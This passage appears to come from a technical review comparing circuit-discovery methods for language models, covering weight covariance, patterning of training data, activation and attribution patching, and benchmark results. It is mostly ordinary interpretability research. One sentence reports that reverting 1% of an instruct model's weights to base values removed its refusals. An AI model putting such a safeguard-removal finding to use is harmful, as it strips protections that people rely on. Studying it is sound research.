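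Interaction curvature comes from second derivatives of the predictions, which Ji and colleagues computed by comparing the outputs at several small scalings. It is therefore neither a sampled covariance nor the curvature of the loss that determines Σ.

They tested it by correlating it across checkpoints, for each pair of components, with the non-additive part of joint ablation, which is the effect of removing both components minus the sum of the separate effects. On three new batches of strings, the median correlation for circuit pairs was 0.44 to 0.56. Adjusting for the loss, the training step and the Fisher matrix of the two scalings reduced it to between 0.14 and 0.16, compared with about 0.05 for control pairs. Resampling blocks of checkpoints gave intervals above zero for the circuit pairs, so the association is probably real, but it is weak.

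A positive correlation across checkpoints means that a pair interacts more strongly at checkpoints where its curvature is higher. To find modules, a clustering algorithm would rely on a comparison between pairs at the same checkpoint, and the correlation doesn't show that pairs with high curvature interact more strongly than the others there.

The off-diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix is more relevant to weight covariance, since Σ depends on such entries in the Gaussian case. Ji and colleagues used this entry only as a control and don't report how well it predicts the effect of joint ablation by itself. They also subtracted the effect expected from a simplified model with the same Fisher matrix, in which the token scores respond linearly to each scaling. Their result therefore concerns what remains after accounting for the Fisher matrix. The measurements needed to test the off-diagonal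 entry as a predictor already exist for all 86 pairs and 154 checkpoints.

### Eight heads that single ablations miss

Measurements of single components can fail badly, as they do for the eight heads in layer 0, which all help to encode the current bracket. The table shows how much the preference for the correct bracket fell when Ji and colleagues removed all eight heads at once, and the sum of the changes when they removed them one at a time. It also gives the group's estimated local learning coefficient as a share of the sum of its members' coefficients.

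| Training step | Fall when all eight are removed | Sum of eight separate falls | Joint coefficient / sum of separate coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.38 | −0.08 | 0.98 |
| 32,000 | 2.80 | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| 143,000 | 1.56 | 1.33 | 0.94 |

At step 32,000, the intact model's preference was 3.55, so removing the whole group eliminated most of it. The effects of removing each head separately added up to almost zero. This was partly because some effects cancelled, but even their absolute sizes added up to only 0.46, so the heads were largely redundant. By the end of training, the redundancy among the same eight heads had mostly disappeared.

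Adding up the Fisher traces doesn't solve the problem. Changes in the sum correlated at 0.71 with changes in the summed effects of single ablations on the predictions, but at only 0.03 with changes in the effect of joint ablation.

The joint local learning coefficient didn't reveal the redundancy either, although it can in the example of a perfect backup. At step 32,000 it was only 2% below the sum, a difference within the sampling error. This may be partly due to the settings, because at the temperature the researchers used, the estimate is nearly proportional to the Fisher trace, and the traces of separate components always add exactly. A higher $t$ could give a different result.

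Joint ablation also has a weakness, because its result depends on what replaces the missing outputs. In another test at the final checkpoint, setting the eight outputs to zero lowered the preference by 1.78 on synthetic strings, while replacing each output with its average at that position lowered it by only 0.14. Most of the group's contribution there was apparently the same for every string, so the zero ablation mainly removed a constant that later layers depended on. On natural text, zeroing the outputs lowered the preference by 2.28 and averaging them lowered it by 1.69, so the group's response to the particular input mattered much more.

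### Patterning the induction circuit

An analyst can also use susceptibilities to design new training data. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, describe this as the reverse of interpretability. Let $d\mu$ be a small change in the posterior averages tied to the components, and $dh$ a small change in how much weight each kind of data receives. Leaving out a constant factor, the susceptibility matrix connects them:

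$$d\mu=\chi\,dh$$

If we want a particular $d\mu$, the smallest change in the data that should produce it is

$$dh=\chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu$$

where $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse, which gives a best approximate solution when no exact one exists. The principal patterns of $\chi$ come in pairs, with a pattern $u_k$ over components, a pattern $v_k$ over data and a strength $\sigma_k$. To produce the change $u_2$, one reweights the data by $v_2/\sigma_2$.

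Wang and Murfet tried this on the small two-layer transformer. They computed susceptibilities for about 4,000 training steps' worth of text and scored each token on the second principal component, which Baker and colleagues had linked to the induction circuit. The tokens with the most negative scores were mostly parts of repeated phrases. Wang and Murfet then trained new models with the loss on these tokens multiplied by zero, one, two or four, using four random seeds for each weighting.

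With a weight of zero, induction heads almost never formed. With weights of two and four, they formed earlier and scored higher on a standard induction test. Models with a weight of four often had three induction heads, while normal models typically had one and sometimes two. The weight affected previous-token heads similarly.

These results confirm that the second component picks out data that the circuit needs. They are weaker evidence about modules, because removing repeated phrases from the loss should prevent induction no matter how we find the phrases. Wang and Murfet compare different weights for the same tokens, but they don't compare their chosen tokens with those selected by a simple rule for finding repeated pairs, or with an equal number of random tokens. Without such controls, we can't tell how much the susceptibilities contributed.

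Both types of head responded, which is some evidence that they develop as a unit. But a two-step circuit would need both types regardless of what the matrix looked like, and the intervention affected more than the circuit. With a weight of zero, the model's susceptibilities to word endings, numbers and opening brackets also changed. Wang and Murfet say that the second component reflects a balance between the induction circuit and the rest of the model, not the circuit alone.

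A more convincing test would use two predicted groups. Changing the data for either group should change the effect of ablating that group but not the effect of ablating the other, as in a double dissociation in neuroscience.

Wang and Murfet also changed the "fin" of spacing tokens that had appeared on the map of the same transformer. The fin lost its shape when they replaced runs of spaces in the training text with single spaces. When they lengthened runs of closing curly brackets, a new fin formed for the brackets. They chose these changes by looking at the map, not by inverting the matrix. The experiments show that the map reflects regularities in the training data, but they don't test any group of components.

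### Choosing between two algorithms

The same paper includes a harder test, whose result doesn't seem obvious in advance. A network must decide whether a string of round brackets is correctly nested. The training data leaves out strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an invalid order, so the network can get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting the brackets. Its answers on the missing strings show which algorithm it learned.

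Wang and Murfet measured how each training example affected the local learning coefficient of networks that had learned either algorithm. When two solutions have equal loss, training should favour the one with the lower coefficient. Strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end raised the coefficient of the nesting solution. Both algorithms reject these strings, so adding more of them doesn't directly train the network to use one algorithm over the other.

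All 100 networks trained with extra strings of this kind learned to count. Their average accuracy on the missing strings was 0.004, compared with 0.310 for networks trained on the original data. A second set of strings, meant to favour nesting, raised the average to 0.497.

The second intervention worked, but not in the way the researchers expected. They predicted that these strings would raise the coefficient of the counting solution, but the strings lowered the coefficients of both solutions, with a larger drop for nesting. The measurements were therefore useful for selecting data even though one prediction about the mechanism failed. The experiment concerns algorithms implemented by whole networks and doesn't show which components carry them out.

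### Debiasing a reward model

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues applied the approach to a much larger model, a reward model with 9 billion weights. Reward models score answers and are used to train language models. They learn from pairs of answers in which people or other models preferred one, and often end up favouring long or heavily formatted answers. The researchers trained their reward model on 74,508 pairs, then estimated how each pair affected its loss on a benchmark called RM-Bench. The wrong answer is longer or more formatted than the right one in the benchmark's hard split, and the reverse is true in the easy split.

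They reweighted the training pairs to raise the loss on the easy split and lower it on the hard one, and then retrained. Averaged over five seeds, accuracy on the hard split rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while accuracy on the easy split fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The gain came from a benchmark that had also defined the target, but accuracy on a second benchmark fell by only 1.4 percentage points. (The researchers had consulted the second benchmark when choosing their settings, so it isn't fully independent.)

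This study includes a control that the induction experiment lacks, using weights based only on the length of the answers. These weights overshot the target and did much more damage on the second benchmark, so the susceptibilities contained useful information beyond length.

The researchers also traced a side effect. On safety questions that the model should answer, accuracy in the easy split fell by 44.1 points. They suspected that the cause was 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. Resetting their weights to 1 and retraining reduced the fall to 13.3 points, which is good evidence that these pairs caused most of it.

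None of this tests whether the reward model has modules, because the matrix contains no components. The same weights raised accuracy on the hard split by 16.0 and 13.6 points on models from the same family with 2 and 27 billion parameters. Those models have different parameters and different heads, so the method's success can't depend on locating particular parts of the 9-billion-parameter model. On a model from another family, the gain was only 2.8 points.

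The intervention was also far too large for the linear formula to be reliable. The predicted changes in loss were about as big as the losses themselves, and 5.3% of pairs received negative weights, so the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs. They conclude that the theory gives a direction for the change, and that its usefulness at this size is an empirical finding.

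### Whether a response predicts further training

Susceptibilities describe how an average over the local posterior would change, whereas patterning changes what a network learns during training. Truong (2026) makes a related distinction in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*. A measurement can help predict how a network will respond to an intervention without being enough to identify other networks that will respond the same way.

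Truong trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 97, saved checkpoints and then continued training from each of them. In one branch, Truong tripled weight decay, which shrinks the weights, for 200 steps. A control branch used the same data in the same order without this change. The response was the difference in test loss between the two branches after 500 steps. Its reliability was 0.93 on fresh runs, so a checkpoint has a characteristic response that one could try to predict.

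Fifteen measurements of the weights, activations and gradients helped to predict this response within a training run, even after accounting for the size of the weights and the loss. Truong then used them to match checkpoints that should respond alike but came from different runs. The matches were 16.1% better than those based on weight size and loss alone. But in a control that shuffled the extra information between runs, 30% of the shuffles did at least as well, so the improvement was not evidence that the measurements were comparable across runs.

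This doesn't refute patterning. Truong studied a tiny model, changed the optimiser instead of the data and didn't measure susceptibilities. Wang and Murfet also retrained their networks and saw the induction circuit change in the predicted direction across several seeds. The objection applies more strongly to claims that two networks with similar susceptibilities or groups are in the same state and will develop the same way.

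Ji and colleagues repeated their measurements of Pythia-1B on new strings, but all 154 checkpoints come from a single training run. The correlations they found between geometry and ablation over training might not hold in other runs. Testing this would require the same measurements on a model trained again from a different seed.

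## How the method compares with activation-based and gradient-based circuit discovery

Most researchers who look for circuits keep the network's weights fixed. They choose a task, change the activations (the numbers the network computes while processing an input) and see which changes affect the answer. Faster versions use gradients to predict the effects of these changes. Researchers have tested both approaches much more thoroughly than weight covariance, including on shared benchmarks.

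### Patching activations

The most studied task is indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model should complete "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to" with "Anna". Activation patching also needs a corrupted prompt with a different answer, such as the same sentence with "Anna gave a ball to" at the end. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store every component's output.
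2. Run it on the clean prompt again, but replace one component's output with the stored output from the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how far the score of "Anna" falls relative to the score of "Tom".
4. Repeat for every other component.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls this noising. Noising shows which components the answer needs. The reverse, denoising, puts a clean output into the corrupted run to find which components are enough to restore the answer.

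*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced automated circuit discovery (ACDC), which applies the same idea to connections. As *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes it, the algorithm treats the model as a directed graph and works backwards from the output. It replaces the signal along each edge in turn with the signal from the corrupted prompt. If the predictions change by less than a threshold, it permanently deletes the edge. The edges that remain are the circuit. In tests on tasks that researchers had already analysed by hand, ACDC recovered most of the known circuit.

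ACDC deletes edges one at a time, so it can miss backup components. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, deleting the first has no effect, but deleting the second then breaks the behaviour. ACDC would therefore keep only the one it tested last.

One can also group units without patching, by recording each unit's activation on many inputs, correlating the records and clustering the result, as geneticists do with genes. Units with correlated inputs then look related even if they do separate jobs. In the earlier network with two mechanisms, the activations $a_1x_1$ and $a_2x_2$ have a correlation of 0.5 because their inputs do. The corresponding correlation between weights was only −0.003 at $\gamma=1$.

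### Predicting the effect of a patch from gradients

Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with a linear estimate. If $m$ is the score difference, $o_c$ the clean output of component $c$ and $o_c'$ its corrupted output, the effect of the patch is approximately

$$\Delta m\;\approx\;(o_c'-o_c)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial o_c}$$

One backward pass gives the gradient for every component, so the procedure takes two forward passes and one backward pass, as *RelP* (2025) notes. Edge attribution patching (EAP), from *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), scores the edge from one component to another using the gradient at the receiving component's input. It then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

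Gradient-based estimates can miss important components. *AtP* (2024) identifies two causes. A component's attention may be saturated, so that small changes have no effect, or large positive and negative effects may cancel. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) reports that the estimate for one head in the IOI circuit was 4.4 times too small. A correction using second derivatives generally improved the circuits, though not for every model.

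The integrated-gradients version of EAP, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) uses five points and reports that three would probably be enough. With one point, EAP-IG is the same as EAP. The circuits EAP-IG finds reproduce the model's behaviour well, even though its scores are not accurate estimates of the patching effects.

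The small networks from earlier sections show what each method can detect. Suppose two components have outputs $a$ and $b$, both equal to 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The table gives the size of the effect each method assigns to $a$. The last column gives the weight correlation from the Gaussian formula, with $t=100$ and $\gamma=1$.

| Network output | Noising | Denoising | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients | Weight correlation |
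|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $ab$ (both needed) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.99 |
| $a+b$ (effects add) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.99 |
| $a+b-ab$ (perfect backups) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Noising and denoising together distinguish all three networks, which the covariance can't do. But only the covariance describes a pair. In a larger network, the other columns would show that $a$ matters, but not that $b$ is its partner.

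Clustering gradients comes closer to the covariance method. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) take 100 examples of a task. For each example, they average the gradient of the task loss with respect to the weights over five paraphrases. In each layer, they then find the main directions among the 100 gradients, once for the attention heads and once for the MLP. A head scores highly if these directions involve its weights and the examples' gradients point in similar directions. Their method needs no corrupted prompts.

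The Fisher matrix also consists of average products of gradients, so these directions are roughly the steepest ones in the loss. The weight covariance contains similar information, but its variance is largest in the flat directions. Zhang and colleagues also treat each layer separately, so their main directions can't link a previous-token head to an induction head.

In GPT-2 small, the ten top-ranked heads all belonged to a published IOI circuit of 26 heads, and EAP-IG did equally well. Choosing ten of the model's 144 heads at random would find about two. Zhang and colleagues then grouped components by the tasks they mattered for. Six of the seven that seemed specific to IOI were in the published circuit. This groups components by how they respond to data, as the rows of the susceptibility matrix do, rather than by whether they move together. IOI was one of the twelve tasks whose gradients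 Zhang and colleagues used, although they describe the result as unsupervised.

### Passes through Pythia-1B

If each of Pythia-1B's 144 components feeds every component in a later layer, the graph has 10,009 edges, including those from the input and to the output. The table counts passes for one batch of prompts, except for sampling, which uses a new batch at every step.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
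|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching or EAP | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient clustering | 1 | 1 |
| EAP-IG, five points | about 5 | 5 |
| EAP-IG variant that changes activations layer by layer | about 80 | 80 |
| Activation patching of every component | 146 | 0 |
| Weight sampling, four chains of 200 steps | 800 | 800 |
| ACDC | up to about 10,000 | 0 |
| Joint ablation of every pair | about 10,300 | 0 |

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) explains that ACDC takes a lot of compute because every edge needs its own forward pass. Weight sampling covers all pairs of components with far fewer passes than joint ablation, and one set of samples on general text could serve many tasks. But the figure of 800 steps comes from Baker and colleagues' small transformer. In Pythia-1B, none of the chains with standard settings stayed close enough to the trained model.

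### Results on a shared benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare such methods on the same models and prompts. To test a circuit, they patch everything outside it with corrupted activations. Its faithfulness is

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(C)$ is the score difference with only the circuit intact, $m(N)$ that of the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ that of the model with everything patched. They measure this for circuits of many sizes. CPR is the area under the resulting curve, so higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better.

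*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports most of the following IOI results, measured on hidden test data. The two CMD values for exact patching come from Mueller and colleagues.

| Method | CPR, GPT-2 small | CPR, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of every edge | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
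| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Average of several methods | 2.43 | 1.88 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Exact patching did badly on Qwen even though it measures each edge's effect directly. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they could run it only on fewer examples, and because the effects of changing edges separately don't necessarily predict what happens when many change together. The benchmark also includes a network trained to contain a known circuit. Exact patching scored 0.28 at ranking that network's edges, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, while the best EAP-IG variant scored 0.81.

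*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns the ranking by giving every component or edge a trainable score. At each training step, the method picks a random circuit size, mixes corrupted activations into the low-scoring parts and adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. It took first place on the official leaderboard in 2026, with an average CPR of 5.6 compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

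A CPR that high is not purely a strength, because faithfulness has no upper limit and exceeds 1 when a circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, added up 1 − CMD over twelve combinations of model and task. Matryoshka attribution, which evidently overshoots a lot, scored 1.0, and their own method scored 9.1. The ranking of methods therefore depends on whether one wants the components that most help the answer or a circuit that behaves like the model.

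Methods that succeed on these tasks may fail on others. *Failure by Interference* (2025) reports that EAP and similar approximations gave no reasonably faithful circuit for balancing parentheses, so the researchers went back to exact patching. CPR and CMD also don't test for modules. A circuit of useful but unrelated components could score well on both.

### Replacement values and backups

| Point of comparison | Weight covariance | Activation patching and ACDC | Attribution patching, EAP and EAP-IG | Gradient clustering |
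|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must one name a task first? | No | Yes, with paired prompts | Yes, with paired prompts | Yes, but without paired prompts |
| Output | Undirected groups | A ranking, or a directed graph from ACDC | A ranking of components or directed edges | A ranking, or groups by task |
| Effect of the replacement value | None, but results depend on $t$, $\gamma$ and the coordinates | Large | Large | None |
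| Perfect backups | Missed | Noising misses them, denoising finds them | Missed by plain gradients, partly found by EAP-IG | Missed, because their gradients are zero |
| Validation | No published test against a known circuit | Direct interventions and benchmarks | Benchmarks and comparison with exact patching | Patching on twelve tasks |

One advantage of weight covariance is that it doesn't need a replacement value. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the corruption method or the metric could change the conclusions. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) give an example from GPT-2 small. They replaced the first MLP's output on the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with its output on a prompt about a carnival in Cologne, and the correct answer fell from first place to 95th.

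Setting the same MLP's output to zero did much less damage. Over many factual prompts, zeroing ranked it ninth among 24 groups of components, whereas the researchers' swap-based measure ranked it first. Guo and colleagues conclude that the two interventions measure different things. Wrong information from a component can cause errors in later layers even if those layers could work without that component.

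Every method has more difficulty with backup components. In the IOI task, GPT-2 small has "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output, and backup heads that become active when the name movers are removed. Patching the name movers as a group had an effect of 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues also held later components at their clean values to prevent them from compensating, the effect was 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

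JuntaLearner patches sets of attention heads together. It gives each head a trainable score, draws sets according to these scores, and raises the scores of heads in the sets whose removal does the most harm. The sets start large and shrink over time. On Llama-3.1-8B, JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head separately.

But accounting for sets of heads improved the results only slightly. The researchers scored each ranking by how much removing its top heads hurt performance, averaged over fifteen combinations of model and task. JuntaLearner scored 0.65 with one configuration per model, exact patching of single heads scored 0.64, and EAP scored 0.56. Holding later components fixed during training helped mainly on Qwen3, and only on one of three measures.

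### Every weight change is a patch

An exact identity connects these methods with weight sampling. Suppose we change the weights of one component $c$ by $u$. Earlier components don't depend on $c$, so their outputs stay the same. Later components depend on the change only through $c$'s output, which becomes $o_c(x;u)$ on input $x$. As Ji and colleagues point out, the changed network therefore makes exactly the same prediction as the original network with the new output patched in:

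$$p_{w+u}(\cdot\mid x)\;=\;p_w^{\,o_c\,\to\,o_c(x;u)}(\cdot\mid x)$$

This holds for $u$ of any size, so any weight sample in which only one component changes is also a patching experiment in which the sampler determines the replacement value.

Most activation patches to an attention head can't be reproduced by changing the head's weights. A head in GPT-2 small has 196,608 weights, excluding biases, while a patch can set 768 numbers at each position, or about 15 million numbers for 1,000 prompts of 20 tokens. A corrupted activation also comes from another prompt, so it can contain information that isn't in the head's current input.

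Some patches do match large weight changes. For example, setting a head's output weights to zero has the same effect as zeroing its output, but it moves the weights by their full typical size, twice the limit Ji and colleagues set for keeping the model's predictions intact. Covariance therefore describes the response to a small family of patches close to the clean activations, and there is no general reason for it to predict the effect of a swap or a deletion.

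### What sampling adds to gradients

For small movements the covariance follows from the Fisher matrix, so one can compute it from gradients without sampling. With gains, which scale a component's whole output, it even follows from attribution patching. Take the log-probability of the next token as the metric and zero as the replacement value, and let $s_a$ be the resulting attribution score of component $a$ on one prompt. The entry of the Fisher matrix for the gains of $a$ and $b$ is

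$$F_{ab}=\mathbb{E}\big[s_a\,s_b\big]$$

averaged over prompts and over next tokens drawn from the model's own predictions. The reason is that the derivative of the log-probability with respect to a gain equals the attribution score with its sign reversed, and the two signs cancel in the product. The gain covariance is then $(tF+\gamma I)^{-1}$.

Ordinary attribution patching averages the scores for each component and discards the products of scores for pairs of components. Keeping these products would give an estimate for every pair in Pythia-1B from one forward and one backward pass per prompt. This takes far less computation than sampling, so anyone proposing to sample should show what the extra computation adds.

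Measurements on single components suggest that going beyond a quadratic approximation of the loss adds little. When Ji and colleagues moved weights by about 2.5% of their typical size, the average loss was within 0.04% of the quadratic prediction. Estimates from chains that had moved too far had a partial correlation of 0.50 with changes during training in the quartic coefficient, which describes how the loss departs from a quadratic at larger distances. The partial correlation with changes in the Fisher trace was −0.07. These estimates therefore reflected how the loss grew far from the trained weights. That growth followed a trend shared by many components and wasn't a good guide to any one component's role.

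Sampling could still help find groups of components, because some links between components don't appear in the Fisher matrix. But those links often don't appear in the covariance either, so an analyst would need other statistics from the samples.

### Splitting the weights into parts

All the methods so far take the components as given, while parameter decomposition tries to learn them from the weights. In 2026 work from the interpretability company Goodfire, Bushnaq and colleagues split a 67-million-weight model into rank-one pieces. They trained the pieces to add up to the original matrices while using as few as possible on each input.

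A second network predicts how important each piece is for a given token, from 0 to 1. A piece with importance 0 may be removed wholly or partly, and one with importance 1 must stay. Training tests many combinations of removals, some random and some chosen by an adversary to disrupt the model's predictions the most. The predictions should stay about the same under all of them.

Testing partial removals is stricter than removing all the unimportant pieces at once. If two pieces cancel each other, removing both is harmless but removing either one changes the output, so the method has to count both as important. The method is less suited to detecting backups. In the network $a+b-ab$, the output stays at 1 as long as $a$ is intact, so the method could mark $a$ as important and its backup $b$ as unnecessary. The method's preference for few pieces would favour that solution.

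Like weight covariance, parameter decomposition needs no named task or corrupted prompt, and its pieces needn't match whole heads. Bushnaq and colleagues traced connections between the pieces on particular prompts and used their findings to edit how the model predicts emoticons. Their pieces also gave a better balance of sparsity and accuracy than transcoders, which are separate networks trained to imitate MLP layers. Weight covariance has no comparable result. However, repeated decompositions agreed only partly with each other.

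One can also attribute a chosen behaviour to individual weights. Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with its base model and found that restoring 1% of the weights to their base-model values removed refusals while preserving the model's other abilities. This shows which changes were sufficient for that behaviour, but not which of them work together.

### Why large weights can mislead

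The most direct approach would be to read the connections between features from the weights. Multiplying the matrices along the path between two features gives a virtual weight, the direct effect of one feature on the other. But models represent more features than they have dimensions (superposition), which complicates this approach.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) illustrate the problem in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* with 100 features stored in 20 dimensions. The virtual weight between two features is the dot product of their vectors. Because 100 vectors in 20 dimensions can't all be at right angles, many pairs have a nonzero weight that does nothing useful. In their first toy model, the useful weights were similar in two networks trained from different seeds, while the interference weights were unrelated. They present these results as preliminary.

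Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* finds the same problem in a one-layer transformer trained on text. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to the output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. A clustering algorithm based on the sizes of virtual weights would treat the two tokens as strongly connected.

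The researchers had more success ranking the weights by their effect on the model's predictions, which they estimated with the Fisher matrix. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. But the expanded model has about 331 million virtual weights, so roughly 99 million remained, 34 times as many as the original transformer has.

Weight covariance avoids part of this problem because it depends on the loss and not on the size of a weight. But an analyst shouldn't apply it to virtual weights without a control, because all 331 million virtual weights are computed from 2.9 million parameters, and many must therefore covary whatever the model has learned.

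### No common test yet

No study appears to have run weight covariance and a rival method on the same circuit benchmark. Ji and colleagues came closest. They compared local geometry with ablations on one bracket circuit and found a weak link between interaction curvature and joint ablation. They didn't form groups from a covariance matrix or compare such groups with the output of EAP or ACDC.

The methods are hard to compare partly because MIB expects a ranking or a set of edges for a named task, while covariance gives undirected groups. One could start from a head that patching has shown to matter, then add the heads whose gains are most strongly correlated with its own. A more direct test would have each method propose groups of a fixed size for joint ablation. GPT-2 small on IOI would suit this test because it has a published 26-head circuit with known backups, and computing its gain covariances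 takes only one forward and one backward pass per prompt.
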